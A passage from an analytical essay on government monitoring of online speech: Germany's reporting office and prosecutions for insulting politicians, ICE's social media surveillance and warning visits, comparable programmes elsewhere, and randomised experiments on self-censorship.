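Officials had expected 250,000 reports a year under an earlier German law that was meant to make platforms report illegal posts, according to heise online. The federal police reporting office (ZMI) was receiving about a tenth of that, and the number has since fallen. It received 4,962 reports in the first half of 2026, down from 11,427 a year earlier, according to the news agency dts's *BKA: Hinweise auf strafbare Inhalte im Netz gehen deutlich zurück* (2026).

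The agency links the fall to Hesse, which turned its nationwide hotline into an advice centre for victims in the state. Reports fell by 6,465, and the Hesse hotline had sent 6,424 in the first half of 2025. One state's decision could therefore account for nearly the whole decline, without any change in how Germans behave online. The earlier rise also reflects the hotlines' activity as much as it reflects crime.

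### Insults to politicians

Section 188 of the German criminal code gives politicians special protection. Insulting a politician in a way likely to significantly impede their public work can bring a fine or up to three years in prison, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany sees record number of ‘criminal’ insults against politicians* (2026). Section 188 cases made up 16% of those the ZMI forwarded in early 2024 and 45% in the second quarter of 2025. In all of 2025, the office received 6,246 reports under the section, about 30% more than the year before, according to osna.fm's *Germany Hits Record 6,246 Politician‑Insult Charges, Sparking Urgent Push for §188 Reform*.

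Critics see these cases as political policing, and the best-known ones help their argument. Brussels Signal writes that police raided the home of a Bavarian pensioner who had shared a meme calling the vice-chancellor a "moron", after a report from the Hesse hotline. A court convicted the editor David Bendels over a picture of Nancy Faeser, then interior minister, holding a sign that read "I hate freedom of opinion". A paper published by the Bundestag (2025) cites his case as an argument against section 188. ntv's *Justizminister wollen Paragrafen zu Politikerbeleidigungen eindampfen* (2026) reports that a Facebook user had to pay for calling Chancellor Friedrich Merz "Lügenfritz", roughly "lying Fritz". Another pensioner got a letter from the police for calling Merz "Pinocchio".

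Left Party leader Jan van Aken told the magazine *Stern* that free expression suffers when people can't tell criticism from a criminal insult, a view close to Schauer's. Elisa Hoven, a law professor and constitutional judge in Saxony, also warned of self-censorship. Neither offered evidence that people had begun to post less.

Defenders reply that the authorities are enforcing a law that parliament passed, and that the ZMI only makes a first assessment, which prosecutors and courts can reject. The law's wording also favours no party. Police recorded 5,140 politically motivated offences against party members and representatives in 2025, and the AfD was the most frequent target, according to dpa's *Attacks on German party members rise, AfD most targeted in 2025* (2026). Boris Rhein, the conservative premier of Hesse, thinks career politicians must put up with some insults but considers the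 intimidation of volunteer local politicians especially damaging. Volunteers may well decide that serving on a town council isn't worth the abuse.

By June 2026, support for a change extended well beyond the AfD and the Left. The conservative CDU and the Greens were open to abolishing the offence, while the Social Democrats warned against it, according to ntv's *CDU und Grüne für Abschaffung der "Politikerbeleidigung"* (2026). MOZ's *Beleidigung von Politikern* reported that almost every party favoured abolition but the Social Democrats were blocking it. Yet the Social Democrats' justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, said that politicians must put up with more than other citizens, according to *Hubig* (2026).

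Koedel (2026) reports in *Justizminister wollen Paragraf zur Politikerbeleidigung einschränken* that the state justice ministers proposed a compromise that would keep the higher penalties only for insults to local politicians. The Bundestag will make the final decision. Even if it agreed, insulting a chancellor would remain an offence, because the ordinary law on insults also protects politicians.

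Much of this dispute is about the statute, so improving KIVI or the ZMI would not settle it. Even a perfectly accurate office would forward "Lügenfritz" if the courts treat the word as a crime. Germany compares well with Kennesaw State in one respect, because parliament voted in 2021 to bring insults to politicians under section 188 and can vote to remove them. But the law did not change between early 2024 and mid-2025, when the number of section 188 cases that the ZMI forwarded each quarter more than tripled. People may have insulted politicians more often, or the hotlines may have paid more attention to insults, and the published figures fit either explanation.

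### Ninety-nine to one

The ZMI also gives reports a provisional political label. From June 2021 to July 2025, it assigned 22,957 to right-wing crime, 233 to left-wing crime, 4,120 to foreign ideologies, 514 to religious ideology and 19,037 to "other". heise online presents the right-wing and left-wing figures as covering only the 18 months to mid-2025, but the five categories add up to 46,861, far more reports than the ZMI received in that time.

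The AfD member of parliament Martin Renner called the gap between right and left "a frightening imbalance" and accused the authorities of knowingly accepting it. The gap is certainly enormous, but it combines two quantities:

right-wing reports / left-wing reports = (illegal right-wing posts / illegal left-wing posts) × (chance that a right-wing one gets reported / chance that a left-wing one does)

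The left side of the equation is about 99. Bias in reporting would raise the last factor, and a real difference in offending would raise the factor before it. The ZMI's figures are not enough to separate the two.

General police statistics offer one possible comparison. The official fact sheet *Bundesweite Fallzahlen 2025 Politisch motivierte Kriminalität* lists 42,544 right-wing and 13,490 left-wing offences, a ratio of about 3.2. If illegal posts had the same ratio, a right-wing one would have to be about 31 times as likely as a left-wing one to reach the ZMI, and Renner would have a very strong case.

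The ratio online is probably different from the one in the police statistics, which include offences that nobody can commit in a post, such as breaking a window. Germany also bans Nazi symbols and Holocaust denial, and people on the far right break those bans much more often than people on the left. Symbols alone account for 41% of the cases the ZMI forwarded. A neutral office would therefore forward many more far-right cases than left-wing ones, though nobody knows whether the ratio would be 10 to one or 100 to one.

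The pattern also depends on which offences are counted. The Thüringer Landtag's *Straftaten gegen Amts- und Mandatsträger sowie Kommunalpolitiker im Jahr 2023* covers 347 offences, online and offline, against officeholders and local politicians in the state of Thuringia. Police labelled 83 of them left-wing, 62 right-wing and 199 "other". Someone who calls the chancellor a liar may have no recognisable ideology, so many insults to politicians probably end up under "other" and don't affect the left-right comparison.

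To tell bias apart from differences in offending, researchers could draw a random sample of public posts, have lawyers judge them without seeing who wrote them, and find out what share of the illegal posts on each political side had reached the ZMI. The sample would have to be huge because illegal posts are rare. A simpler test would compare how often the ZMI rejects reports about right-wing and left-wing posts. If the hotlines reported right-wing posts on weaker grounds, the ZMI should reject a larger share of them, unless it shared the hotlines' bias. The government has published rejections by quarter but not by political label.

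### After the report

The ZMI never learns whether a report led to a charge or a conviction. The government justifies this by data minimisation, the principle that an authority should hold no more personal data than it needs. The principle is meant to protect the people in the files, but it also keeps the ZMI from finding out how often it was wrong about them. Anonymous totals from the states would solve this problem. For now, the office measures its success by how often it works out where an author is. It worked this out in about 87% of the relevant cases it completed, including 13% in which the author seemed to be abroad. The rate was 94% on Facebook and 68% on Telegram.

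Hesse knows little more about what its hotline's reports lead to. The Hessian interior ministry's *Arbeitsweise und Verhältnismäßigkeit der Meldestelle „Hessen gegen Hetze“ im Lichte aktueller Vorgänge* answers a question prompted by the case of the commentator Norbert Bolz. Police searched his home over a suspected banned symbol after the hotline had passed on his post, according to press reports cited in the question. The ministry couldn't say how many searches had resulted from reports, because Hesse's prosecutors don't record searches or whether a case began at the hotline. It added that about 90% of reports had no connection with Hesse, which helps explain why the state later narrowed the hotline's work.

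German police recorded 1,404 cases under section 188 in 2022, 2,598 in 2023, 4,439 in 2024 and 4,792 in 2025. osna.fm's *Police Data Shows Rising Cases Against Public Figures* points out that these are police cases, not convictions. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg has published a justice ministry answer that lists no section 188 convictions in that state in 2021, 23 in 2022 and 36 in 2023.

Baden-Württemberg has about 13% of Germany's people. If it also had 13% of the police cases in 2023, there was roughly one conviction for every ten cases. This is a crude estimate, since courts often decide a case a year or more after the police record it, and some insults never appeared online. Prosecutors also drop trivial cases, so a low rate does not show that nine in ten suspects had done nothing illegal. Suspects who were not convicted still had to deal with the police, and Schauer would expect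 this to deter people.

### Platforms' duty to report threats

Platforms themselves report very little to the police. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires them to report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety, but not insults or banned symbols. The duty also doesn't cover a suicide risk as such, since suicide isn't a crime.

In one year, large platforms reported 61 cases to the BKA under this duty, while the BKA sent them 11,000 links to content it had found, according to heise online's *BKA: Large platforms hardly ever report criminal content*. According to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026), the BKA's deletion requests rose from 7,240 in 2023 to 17,045 in 2024 and about 29,792 in 2025, and platforms complied with more than nine in ten of the 2025 requests.

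Holger Münch, the BKA's president, thinks the platforms take too little responsibility, and 61 reports looks low for services with tens of millions of German users. But the platforms' reports aren't directly comparable with the BKA's removal requests, because the requests cover many kinds of criminal content and Article 18 covers only danger to people. Threats were also rare among the ZMI's cases, and some platforms may send their reports to another country's police.

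Münch wants the BKA to have the power to fine platforms, which it now lacks. If platforms could be fined for failing to report posts but not for reporting too many, they would have a reason to forward anything doubtful. A cautious company would forward a post like Dan's, and the ZMI's staff, who now read about 800 reports a month, would have many more angry jokes to sort through.

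## Immigration, police and intelligence monitoring in practice

The posts that reach Germany's federal police are mostly about politicians, minorities and banned symbols. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also collects posts about itself. It decides which of them are threats, and its officers can then visit the people who wrote them. Because ICE arrests and deports people, much of what Americans write about it is angry, and some of those posts closely resemble Dan's remark about burning down the police station.

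In December 2026, The Christian Science Monitor and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published an investigation of this monitoring, based on public documents. These included a 36-page set of requirements for contractors from May 2025 and an August 2025 impact assessment in which the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, described the monitoring and its effects on privacy.

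### What ICE wants from contractors

ICE's stated purpose for monitoring social media is to protect its leaders, staff and buildings from threats that begin online. Maxwell's *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (2026) reports that the May 2025 requirements would let contractors follow posts on platforms such as Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky, look for deleted posts, work out where users are, run photographs through facial recognition and write psychological profiles. Contractors would also label posts as positive, neutral or negative toward the agency. MATR's *UC Berkeley uncovers ICE’s plans to surveil social media in real time* (2026) adds that contractors must report daily, weekly, monthly and yearly, even when they have found nothing.

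In a draft from around the start of 2025, ICE set out the work in more detail:

1. The contractor watches for threats to at least 12 senior leaders, 100 "targets" among other staff and buildings, and 15 employees, operations or sites that ICE names. A "target" here is a person or thing that ICE wants to protect.
2. It tells ICE at once about imminent threats and sends a report by 11 a.m. every day, with screenshots of threatening posts.
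3. It searches the earlier posts of anyone who has made a threat for signs of a "proclivity for violence" or of a potential to carry the threat out. Empathy with a group that has violent tendencies counts as one of these signs.
4. Within 24 hours, it gives ICE whatever public records hold on that person, such as a full name, date of birth, Social Security number, addresses, employer and vehicle. If it can't identify the person fully, it supplies clues such as a possible school or possible relatives.

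The draft also limits contractors to reading public content and bars them from contacting the people who posted it, posing as a real person or using software to get round a site's restrictions. Yet ICE also wanted the text of deleted messages and a way to find out which websites someone had visited before making a threat. A contractor could get deleted posts from a vendor's archive, but it is hard to see how one could learn a stranger's browsing history from public pages.

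The most disputed item is a running total of "negative references to ICE". Read literally, the draft requires names only for people who make threats, and the total is just a number. ICE could defend it as a way of noticing a surge of hostility before an attack. But keeping the count would leave the contractor with a list of critics, as in the water company example. ICE also blurred the line between critics and threats. It wanted contractors to identify people whose language could "potentially lead to violence", which could easily cover Dan's remark, and to look for anything that might disrupt its operations, which would cover a post announcing a peaceful blockade.

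### Older than it looks

ICE was requesting positive, neutral and negative labels at least five years before the May 2025 requirements. *Request for Proposal (RFP) 70CMSW20R00000002* (2020) also includes the same count of negative references and the same interest in psychological profiles. It led to a $5.5 million contract with Barbaricum, a defence and intelligence contractor, according to The Intercept.

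ICE seems to have copied much of the later draft from the 2020 one. Both list Vine, a video platform that closed in 2017, among the sites to monitor. In both, ICE justifies the work with the same sentence, saying that threats have increased "over the last two years", although it wrote the drafts about five years apart. Threats may well have risen in both periods, but the reused sentence is weak evidence of it.

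The monitoring was broad from the start, so the wording doesn't show function creep. If ICE took up every option in the 2020 request, the contract ran until March 2025, through all of Joe Biden's presidency. The warning visits that made the monitoring notorious came in 2026. Earlier visits may have gone unnoticed, but it seems at least as likely that officials' use of the reports changed more than the reports themselves.

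ICE had also used social media against activists before. According to the Brennan Center, ICE monitored the campaigns of the Vermont farm workers' group Migrant Justice, located members for arrest and compiled files on their activities and friends.

### What ICE has asked for and what it has done

ICE attached its May 2025 requirements for the monitoring service to *Threat_Mitigation_and_Monitoring* (2025), a notice that asked small businesses whether they could do the work. The notice was market research and awarded no contract, though some coverage treats the requirements as an order that contractors are already carrying out. ICE did intend to buy the service, since an ICE forecast described a $5 million to $10 million contract that would follow an existing one. The August 2025 assessment is better evidence of a working programme. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly*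 (Wilkins, 2026) reports that ICE has assigned the monitoring to two of its units, Homeland Security Investigations and the Office of Professional Responsibility.

The table compares the early-2025 draft with what ICE is known to have done.

| Practice | In the draft | Known to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating online threats | Yes | Yes, in well over a hundred cases |
| Counting negative references | Yes | Unclear, as ICE has published no totals |
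| Identifying the authors of posts | Yes, if they make threats | Yes, including authors who deny making any |
| Facial recognition | Yes, to identify people who make threats | Yes, on a crowd outside a detention centre; unclear for posts |
| Psychological profiles | Yes | Unclear |
| Visiting authors with a written warning | No | Yes, at least twice |

The use of AI is only partly documented. ICE explicitly asked for facial recognition, which is a form of AI. Maxwell notes that the December investigation also counted the monitoring among thousands of AI tools across the federal government. But the early-2025 draft calls for "automatic alerts" and sentiment analysis without specifying a method. The Intercept inferred machine learning because companies usually analyse sentiment that way. A New Republic article, reposted by Artistlike, said that AI would "undoubtedly" be a major means of monitoring.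 Both are probably right, since no team could read every public post about ICE. Still, ICE has not explained how it found the posts that led to its visits, and a colleague or a member of the public could have sent them in.

ICE will not tell people that it has collected their posts. According to *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026), an official document suggests that users can opt out by not posting. The document may say this only because Homeland Security's impact assessments have to explain what choice people have about the use of their data, but it still amounts to recommending self-censorship. Someone who followed the advice would stop posting about ICE and probably about everything else, since no one outside the agency knows which posts its contractors select.

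### The warning to Paigelynn Gonyea

In January 2026, the ICE officer Jonathan Ross shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Days later, Paigelynn Gonyea, who posts comedy and skincare reviews from Syracuse, New York, put a photograph of Ross on Instagram. She wrote that the *Minnesota Star Tribune* had identified him and that it was "a great day for Jonathan to be indicted".

Five months later, on 23 June, Gonyea was working at a polling place in a Syracuse library when a Homeland Security agent left her a voicemail. He said that he had just been to her flat, and that in January she had "doxxed" an ICE agent, which usually means publishing private details such as a home address. She was afraid to go outside, so she told him to come in. Two agents arrived with a file that held a printout of her post about Ross and, by her account, listed her address, date of birth, height, weight and eye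 colour. They asked her to sign a notice that she might have broken the law against threatening federal officers and to take down whatever had caused the visit, but she did neither.

Homeland Security told NPR (*She posted about ICE*, 2026) that Gonyea had committed a federal crime by publishing an officer's address, but it offered no evidence and didn't say which post it meant. Gonyea replied that she had searched her accounts and found no address. She had weakened her position by captioning a video of the visit "for when I doxxed Jonathan Ross in January", though she told NPR she had meant to put "doxxed" in quotation marks. By December, prosecutors had reportedly not charged her, and she had filed a records request for the evidence behind the warning.

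Gonyea's account looks stronger for now. The only post she saw in the agents' file was about the indictment, and anyone in the United States may lawfully write such a post. If Ross's address had been on her page since January, ICE left him exposed for five months before sending a form. Homeland Security could still settle the question, because a vendor's archive might hold a post she deleted.

The local Republican election commissioner, Kevin Ryan, called the visit "a comedy of errors" and blamed both Gonyea for inviting the agents in and the agents for entering. Some of the alarm was about the visit's location, but the agents had tried her home first, and a visit there would have raised the same question about her post.

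### Other warnings, subpoenas and files

ICE officers also went to the home of David Streever in Rochester, New York, and then tracked him down while he was travelling, to warn him about a critical email he had sent to the agency's acting director, Todd Lyons. ICE needed no monitoring software to find that email, but Talking Points Memo's *ICE’s Round-the-Clock Digital Dragnet* treats such warnings as part of a larger programme against online critics. Streever refused to sign and has sued. First Amendment Watch quotes his lawyer as saying that the email didn't "even come close" to a threat.

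If a critic posts under a false name, Homeland Security can send the platform an administrative subpoena, a demand for the user's details that no judge has to approve. In several cases listed by EFF, the department withdrew its subpoena after the user went to court. One concerned a retired man in Philadelphia who had emailed criticism to a federal prosecutor. In two cases, the government followed the withdrawal with a grand jury subpoena. PayPal and its subsidiary Venmo didn't wait for a legal challenge and handed over data about a racial justice group in Minnesota 13 days after the date of the subpoena.

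The best figure for the scale of these investigations comes from an ICE official's court declaration. The Office of Professional Responsibility investigated 131 cases of doxxing and threats against ICE employees between January 2025 and March 2026, about nine a month. WIRED could find only one prosecution in which the office's work was credited. The defendant pleaded guilty to harassing an ICE lawyer and her mother. He had lived in the mother's building and began his campaign in January 2024, a year before the period the figure covers.

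One prosecution doesn't mean that the other 130 cases were baseless, because some may still be under way and prosecutors don't always name the office that investigated. But ICE did not answer WIRED's questions about charges, so outsiders can't tell whether most of the 131 cases involved death threats or posts like Gonyea's. The difference matters because officials have argued that even filming ICE officers at work is doxxing.

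The investigations may also weaken oversight within ICE. The Office of Professional Responsibility mainly inspects detention centres and investigates staff misconduct. It published 192 inspection reports in 2023, 160 in 2024 and 102 in 2025. Nobody has shown that it moved inspectors to online cases, and some reports may be late.

ICE says it keeps no database of protesters. In an April 2026 letter to members of Congress, Lyons repeated this but wrote that the agency treats information about people it has encountered but not arrested as an official record. Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE denies having a protester database*, reports that Xenia Pantos, a therapist in Maine, stopped a car for a few minutes to watch ICE agents at work. Hours later, a man who said he was from Homeland Security phoned Pantos's spouse, Carly Williams, who owned the car. He warned her that people who did this were going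 on a domestic terrorist watch list. In March, when the couple drove back from Canada in another car, a border officer asked Williams to describe the first one. The department declined to comment on their account.

Pantos came to the government's attention through a parked car, so this case isn't evidence of how well software interprets posts. It does suggest that a record can follow someone who has done nothing unlawful. Pantos was too frightened to observe ICE again, while Gonyea kept her post up and also published the warning. Threats of punishment silence some people and provoke others, so single cases can't show how much speech a programme suppresses.

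### From threats to deportation

In October 2025, a third part of ICE, the one that carries out deportations, asked companies about a service that would use social media posts and commercial databases to find people's addresses, vehicles and associates. The background section of ICE's *Lead Development and Open-Source Intelligence / Social Media Contract* (2025) refers to foreigners who threaten public safety or national security. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations* lists this, too, as a request for information, so the request doesn't prove that the service exists.

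ICE licensed Zignal Labs' software in 2025 for $5.7 million over five years. Patel and Ruppert, writing for the Brennan Center, count it as part of a spending spree of up to $25 million that also covers phone tracking, facial recognition and hacking tools. Outsiders would need ICE's search logs to tell whether its staff use the software to look for people with deportation orders or for people who insult the agency.

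The State Department's programme for foreign students selects people by opinion more openly. The programme, called "Catch and Revoke", began in March 2025 and uses AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of support for Hamas or other listed terrorist groups. Later that month, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he might have revoked more than 300 visas.

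Rubio's figure doesn't show how many of those cases began with software. In the best-known case, officers arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, a year after she co-wrote an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. She spent about six weeks in detention. A Homeland Security official later testified that most of the names his team had examined came from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of hating Israel. The government may therefore have relied less on AI than the programme's publicity implied, but students who believed the publicity had just as much reason to delete their posts. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records that unions have sued over alleged surveillance of noncitizens.

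### Police monitoring of protest

Geofeedia, whose exposure led Social Sentinel to stop selling to local police, sold a map on which officers could draw a line around a few streets and see public posts sent from inside that area. The company had more than 500 public-safety customers and got its data from Twitter, Facebook and Instagram. In October 2016, the American Civil Liberties Union published records in which Geofeedia advertised its product's use during protests in Ferguson and Baltimore. According to the company's own sales material, police in Baltimore ran photographs from social media through facial recognition and arrested people with outstanding warrants directly from the crowd.

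The police had good reason to look for people who were rioting in Baltimore, but a search by place also collects the posts of everyone who came to march or who lives there. After the records came out, all three platforms cut off Geofeedia's data, and the police lost the product without any court ruling or new law. Such cutoffs protect users only while platforms care what their users think of them, and they do little against vendors who scrape pages without permission.

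Searching by subject has a similar problem. In 2026, Philadelphia's fusion centre, an office where local and federal agencies share intelligence, produced a memo on speech against AI and data centres. A threat to burn down a data centre is a matter for the police, but residents who complain about the noise from one use many of the same words, and they far outnumber the people who make such threats.

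Britain has separate monitoring teams in government and the police. During the covid pandemic, the government's Counter Disinformation Unit, which later became the National Security Online Information Team, looked for false claims about the virus. In 2023, the campaign group Big Brother Watch published files showing that this and other units had recorded criticism of government policy by journalists, academics and members of parliament, including the former Conservative minister David Davis. The government replied that the unit followed trends and did not monitor individuals. Both could be true in a sense, because analysts reporting on a trend have to quote somebody, but they had still recorded a named politician's lawful opinion in a file about disinformation.

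In 2025, the government announced a national police unit to gather intelligence from the internet and help local forces prepare for disorder. It was a response to the riots of summer 2024, which spread partly through false posts about the murder of three girls in Southport. Newspapers described the unit's task as watching for anti-migrant posts. These two tasks will be hard to separate in practice, since a call to gather outside an asylum hotel may lead to a riot or a lawful protest. The unit would need to read both kinds of post to tell them apart, and what it then does with the lawful ones matters more than whether it reads them.

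### Monitoring for the Chinese authorities

The people behind the two Chinese tools OpenAI described in 2025, the "social media listening" tool and the planned "probe", openly wanted to find protests and political content. In October 2025, OpenAI also described a user who asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with police records. That would extend the monitoring from people's posts to their travel. As with the two tools, the evidence shows a plan, not a working system.

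China had a large industry for monitoring public opinion long before ChatGPT. In 2013, *The Beijing News* estimated that two million people did this work. Many worked for companies, including an arm of the *People's Daily*, that sell officials summaries of what the public is saying online. Officials use these summaries to learn about local complaints as well as to find dissidents. A mayor who reads that residents are furious about a polluted river may have it cleaned up before the central government finds out, send the police to visit the person who posted photographs of it, or both. Residents can't easily find out how the mayor responded, because they have no equivalent of the lawsuits and records requests that made ICE's documents public.

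Language models probably affect the cost of social media monitoring, as Weidinger and colleagues forecast, more than its aims. They also let smaller governments set up similar monitoring without hiring large numbers of people to read posts.

### What the agencies can say for themselves

ICE's case for monitoring social media starts from a real danger. Blaze Media's *No, ICE isn’t terrorizing innocent families with social media surveillance*, a defence of the monitoring, cites a shooting at an ICE facility in Texas. Homeland Security claims that death threats against its officers have risen by 8,000% since Donald Trump returned to office. The guilty plea in the harassment case shows that relatives can be victims too. An agency would deserve blame if it ignored a post announcing an attack on its staff, and it has to look for such posts to find them.

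The percentage alone doesn't show how many threats there were. A rise of 8,000% could be an increase from one threat to 81 or from 100 to 8,100. WIRED notes that a *Los Angeles Times* analysis cast doubt on another widely quoted figure, a 1,000% rise in attacks on officers. Officials could strengthen their case by publishing the underlying numbers and what they count as a threat.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring can prevent attacks. After the riots in England in August 2011, a senior London police officer told members of parliament that messages on Twitter and BlackBerry Messenger had warned of attacks on the Olympic site, Oxford Street and two shopping centres. The police sent officers to all of them, and no damage occurred. The rioters might have gone elsewhere anyway, and some of the warnings came from BlackBerry Messenger, a private service, rather than from public posts. The police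 were also looking for something specific during an emergency, and they could protect a street without identifying whoever had written about it. The example therefore supports short searches for planned violence much better than a permanent count of negative references.

Common Dreams (2019) describes two reviews in which the Department of Homeland Security itself found little evidence that broader searches work. In a 2016 brief, officials found that in three of four programmes for screening refugees, social media accounts "did not yield clear, articulable links to national security concerns", even for people who did raise such concerns. In February 2017, the department's inspector general audited seven pilot programmes and concluded that the department had not set up a way to measure whether they worked.

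An ICE official, Louis Rodi, said much the same about visa applicants. He told ProPublica that social media checks had not turned up any threat missing from existing government databases, though he added that "the day may come" when they would. No one can rule out that possibility, so it could justify any search. It has to be weighed against the number of harmless people whose applications a false alarm would delay or block.

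These reviews are nearly ten years old, and current software interprets slang and foreign languages much better than the tools of 2017. The screening they tested is also harder than ICE's threat monitoring, because screening is meant to detect intentions that people have strong reasons to hide, whereas someone who publicly threatens an officer has already provided the evidence. The reviews are therefore strong evidence against "Catch and Revoke" as a way of finding terrorists, but weaker evidence against monitoring posts for open threats.

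The inspector general's complaint about measurement still applies to both. In its early-2025 draft, ICE asked contractors for totals of threats, negative references and posts supplied for review, broken down by day and by platform. It did not ask how many flagged posts were harmless or how many threats were serious. With those two figures and the outcomes of the 131 investigations, Congress could judge whether the programme does more to protect officers or to bother critics. ICE presumably has the records needed to produce this information.

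| Programme | Stated purpose | People it is known to have reached | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE threat monitoring and investigations | Protecting staff and buildings | A man who harassed a lawyer; critics such as Gonyea and Streever | One known guilty plea; warnings; subpoenas |
| ICE's earlier use of social media in Vermont | Enforcing immigration law | Members of Migrant Justice | Files and arrests |
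| "Catch and Revoke" | Finding supporters of terrorism | Foreign students who criticised Israel | Lost visas and detention, with AI's share unknown |
| Geofeedia | Public safety | Rioters, marchers and bystanders | Arrests; platforms cut off the data |
| UK Counter Disinformation Unit | Finding false claims about covid | Some critics of government policy | Entries in government files |
| Tools in OpenAI's reports on Chinese users | Finding protests and "extremist" content | Unknown | OpenAI banned the users; no confirmed deployment |

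## Experiments on self-censorship

Nobody can know what Xenia Pantos or Paigelynn Gonyea would have done without a warning. Randomised experiments avoid this problem by comparing larger groups of people. Researchers remind a randomly chosen group that someone may be watching and don't remind the rest. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so if the reminded group speaks less freely, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the reminder is the cause.

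### Reminders that the state can watch

An early experiment after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about the US National Security Agency (NSA) concerned the "spiral of silence", the theory that people are less likely to speak up if they think most others disagree with them. Wayne State's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* explains that Stoycheff wanted to know how surveillance changes this. In January 2015, she recruited 255 American adults and told 121 of them, three times, that the NSA monitors citizens online. Everyone then saw a made-up Facebook post about US air strikes on Islamic State and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to comment on it, share it, like it or write their own post.

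On average, the reminder had no detectable effect. It seemed to silence people who thought they were in the minority only if they also considered surveillance justified. This result, published in 2016, is weak evidence because the analysis divides 255 people in three ways at once. Stoycheff also asked participants about surveillance after the reminder, which may have changed their answers.

Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, gave more than 500 students at two Chinese universities a scenario about campus life with digital surveillance, surveillance by people, or neither. Both kinds of surveillance made students less willing to express political views or protest. Surveillance by people also reduced their trust in one another and their belief that the regime was legitimate, while digital surveillance had little effect on either. Xu concludes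 that digital surveillance can expand without much public resistance. If so, monitoring may expand partly because it annoys people less than informers do, although students might react more strongly to real monitoring than to a scenario.

Both kinds of surveillance also led students to expect fewer people to join a protest, and Xu's analysis suggests that this expectation mattered more than the loss of trust. This fits Penney's view that people follow others, and also Schauer's view, since a calculating protester knows that the police can more easily punish a small crowd.

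*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run in Kazakhstan in November 2023, less than two years after mass protests in which hundreds of people died. Karpa recruited participants through social media advertisements, and 5,025 completed the survey and passed his checks. All of them read that their answers would stay confidential. One group read nothing more, and a second also read that encryption made it impossible to track their data. The third also read that the government might obtain information about their online activity directly from their internet provider.

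Respondents then judged whether four things were justified, and could choose "prefer not to answer". The table compares the group that read about the government with the group that read nothing more. The 95% interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Subject of the question | Declined without a reminder | Change with a reminder, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
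| Joining protests for political change | 28.5% | +4.2 | 1.1 to 7.3 |
| Helping Russia avoid Western sanctions | 31.7% | +2.5 | −0.6 to 5.6 |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 31.8% | +3.1 | 0.0 to 6.2 |
| Working more than 50 hours a week | 21.7% | −0.4 | −3.1 to 2.3 |

The reminder made no clear difference to the harmless question about working hours, so it probably did not just make people less willing to answer the survey in general. Across the three political questions, refusals rose by 3.3 points on average. Karpa's standard error of 0.9 implies an interval of about 1.5 to 5.1 points, but this is probably too narrow. The separate results would give that standard error if each person's three answers were unrelated, but people who decline one political question are likely to decline others. In the worst case, the interval would run from about 0.2 to 6.4 points. The reminder probably led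 some people to withhold answers, but its effect could be much smaller or larger than three points.

Most of the additional refusals to answer the question about the invasion seem to have come from its opponents. The share calling it unjustified fell from 43.3% to 39.2%, while the share calling it justified rose slightly. A pollster who excluded refusals would have found support rising from 37% to 40%, although people may not have changed their minds.

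### Why a promise of privacy did nothing

The people who read about encryption were no more willing to answer than the group that read no additional text. Karpa suggests that people may feel a loss of privacy more keenly than an equal gain. *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, his plain-language account of the experiment, adds that few people may have believed the promise, because the Kazakh government has intercepted encrypted traffic before. Participants also had good reason to doubt that tracking was impossible, because the survey paid them through their phone numbers and Kazakhs must register their SIM cards with an identity document.

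A promise of privacy can also remind people that they have reason to worry. The Living Library's *Sharing is Daring* summarises an experiment in which prominent privacy notices could trigger the effects that privacy law is meant to prevent. Karpa's message may have reassured some people and alarmed others, leaving the average unchanged.

Karpa's experiment doesn't support his conclusion that privacy technology can't solve the problem of growing surveillance, because nobody read both the reminder about government surveillance and the promise of encryption. He would have needed a fourth group that read both to find out whether encryption helps people who have just learned that the government may be watching. He also didn't test Schauer's prediction about a binding promise not to punish lawful speech, since encryption hides what people say but doesn't limit what officials may do about it.

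### The same people on different days

In an experiment on everyday data collection, Festic, Büchi and colleagues followed 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland for six weeks in 2023 (*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, 2026). They use "dataveillance" to mean the automatic and continuous collection and analysis, by companies or states, of the traces people leave online.

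Participants received a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject every three days, 19 times in all. Each time, they had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned data collection. On one day, some read about an abortion ban in American states, while others read about women who had deleted period-tracking apps for fear that someone would use the data against them. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the subject online.

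People were 0.17 points less comfortable when they read articles about data collection than when they didn't (interval 0.13 to 0.21). But people who received more of these articles over the six weeks were not reliably less comfortable on average than people who received fewer. Festic and colleagues suggest that people mostly react in the moment and don't become quieter in the long term.

They may be right, but the two results would probably have differed anyway. Because everyone had the same 70% chance each time, most people read a similar number of articles about data collection. Take one person who read 10 and another who read 16. If each article lowered comfort by 0.17 only on the day, the second person's average would be lower by

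0.17 × (16 − 10) / 19 ≈ 0.05.

People's usual levels of comfort differed by far more than this, with a standard deviation of 0.82, so a difference of 0.05 between people is much harder to detect than a change in one person. The comparison between people gave an estimate of −0.42 for moving from no such articles to all of them, with an interval of about −0.94 to 0.10. The interval includes zero, but it also includes −0.17, so the two results don't conflict.

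The effect also showed little sign of building up. Participants' comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points from the first prompt to the last. They may have got used to the study, which could hide a slow decline.

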